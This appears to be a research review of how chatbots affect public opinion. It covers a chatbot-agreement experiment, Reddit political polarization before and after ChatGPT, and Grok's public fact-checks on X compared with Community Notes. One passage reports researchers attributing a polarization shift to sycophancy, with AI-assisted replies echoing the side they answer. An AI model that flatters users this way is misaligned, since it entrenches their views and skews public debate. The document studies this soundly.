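Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes the next conversation with a person. Their 83 participants first talked with a version of GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot always agreed with them, always disagreed, or gave an argument for each side. Participants then discussed the same question with a person by text for about ten minutes.

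Among participants who used the opposing chatbot, 59 percent changed their stated position, compared with 33 percent for the agreeing chatbot and 31 percent for the balanced one. In the later discussion, participants who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of exchanges, compared with 31 percent for those who had used the opposing one. This second difference was statistically significant, but the test treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

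The human partner was a member of the research team who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving toward consensus, so the experiment could not show whether participants persuaded anyone. Participants seem to have carried over the chatbot's manner, which might make them worse at passing on its opinions, since someone in an agreeable mood may give way to the next person. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites other research in which AI influenced the language people later used with each other and what groups paid attention to.

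### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for such effects in real discussions. They analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from the months around ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those in congressional speeches. For example, "gun violence" counted as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative.

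Political discussion varies with the seasons, so they subtracted the change around the same date a year earlier:

effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22).

By this measure, comments by liberal-leaning authors became 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning authors became 0.003 more conservative. Hostility fell slightly on both sides. Replies that looked like AI writing moved toward the position of what they were replying to. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, which would push the two sides apart if people mostly reply to their own side.

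The paper also suggests that the influence spread to people who weren't using ChatGPT, possibly because polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more civil. Hostility fell more among frequent commenters, who showed fewer signs of AI use, and it fell even in comments classified as human-written.

The comparison works only if the two winters would have been alike without ChatGPT. But the 2022 midterm elections took place three weeks before its release, and Republicans fought over the House speakership in January 2023. Neither event had a counterpart a year earlier. Wang and colleagues repeated the polarization analysis with earlier start dates, including one close to the midterms, and found no effect, so the elections probably don't explain the polarization result. But these tests can't rule out the effects of events after November 30, and hostility could have fallen because the campaign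 was over.

The evidence that people were using ChatGPT is weaker still. Detection software gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, even though three of the four periods compared were before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues classified the lowest-scoring 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted, and people must have written many of those without help.

Direct use is also unlikely to have produced the effect. If people had written 1 percent of that winter's comments with ChatGPT and nothing else had changed, each of those comments would have had to be 0.3 more extreme to move the average by 0.003. That is 100 times the shift that Wang and colleagues calculate is enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side.

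### Grok's public answers

X users can tag Grok in a reply and get an answer that everyone in the thread can see. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, collected 41,735 of these exchanges between August and November 2025. Users wanted information in 51 percent of them, a fact-check in 22 percent and support for their own argument in 19 percent, with some overlap. Some quoted Grok's earlier answers to back up a point, much as an opinion leader cites a newspaper.

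Few people see a typical answer. After 48 hours, the median answer had 20 views, while the median post that started a thread had 39,304. Users called on Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most readers had probably moved on. But a few answers were much more popular, which raised the average to 147 views. Grok was posting about 13,000 answers an hour, so the weekly total would be roughly

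13,000 × 24 × 7 × 147 ≈ 320 million views.

That figure covers all subjects and counts many people more than once.

Grok also answers far more often than X's correction system, Community Notes, in which users write notes and X displays those that enough raters find helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) found a displayed note on 3.3 percent of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 4.9 percent of 69,157 such posts had received any note.

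One displayed note may still reach more people than thirty answers, because it appears on the post itself. Thirty answers with 147 views each get about 4,400 views, a small fraction of the audience for the median post that starts a thread. But notes usually arrive late, and only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before someone first asked Grok. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that eight AI accounts write between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day.

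In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues (*@Grok Is This True?*), Democrats and Republicans who knew the source responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. On X the source is always visible, so a public answer from Grok may persuade one side of an argument more than the other.

Fact-checks might also affect what people pass on, but the evidence is mixed. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI correctly identified 90 percent of false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not make people significantly better at choosing accurate news to share, while human fact-checks did. In a later experiment described by LSE (2025), fact-checking labels reduced reactions, comments and reposts on misleading political posts, and AI labels worked especially well on Republicans. The posts were fictional, and people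 may behave differently in a survey than among friends.

### The links that researchers have measured

| Link | Measured? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private answer → user's opinion | Yes | Small or no effect from ordinary answers, clear effect from steered ones |
| Assistant → content of a user's post | Yes | Jakesch and colleagues with real writers; Tsirtsis and colleagues with existing texts |
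| Assistant → user's manner in a later conversation | In one small experiment | Song and colleagues |
| Public fact-check → reader's belief | Yes, in a survey | Renault and colleagues |
| Edited post → reader's opinion | Only in simulations | Tsirtsis and colleagues |
| User → opinion of someone the user talks to | Not for assistants | Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, for partisan television |

The last link could make a large difference to the total. Suppose that 8 percent of adults ask an assistant about an election, that its answers move them 2 points, and that each of them talks to three different people who don't use one. The users alone shift national opinion by 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 points. If their listeners move half as far as they did, the total rises to

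0.16 + 0.08 × 3 × 1 = 0.40 points.

If the listeners move only a tenth as far, the total is about 0.21. Carlson's results suggest the lower figure is more realistic for a mild slant.

Researchers could adapt Druckman's design to measure how much influence passes from users to other people. They would give some people an assistant's default answers and others balanced ones, have each person discuss the issue with someone who had seen neither, and then ask the second person's opinion. If they didn't measure opinions beforehand, they would need about 39,000 pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point effect on the second person. An experiment with steered assistants could be much smaller, because the effect on the first person is several times as large. It would at least show whether an assistant's arguments still have an effect when users repeat them to others.
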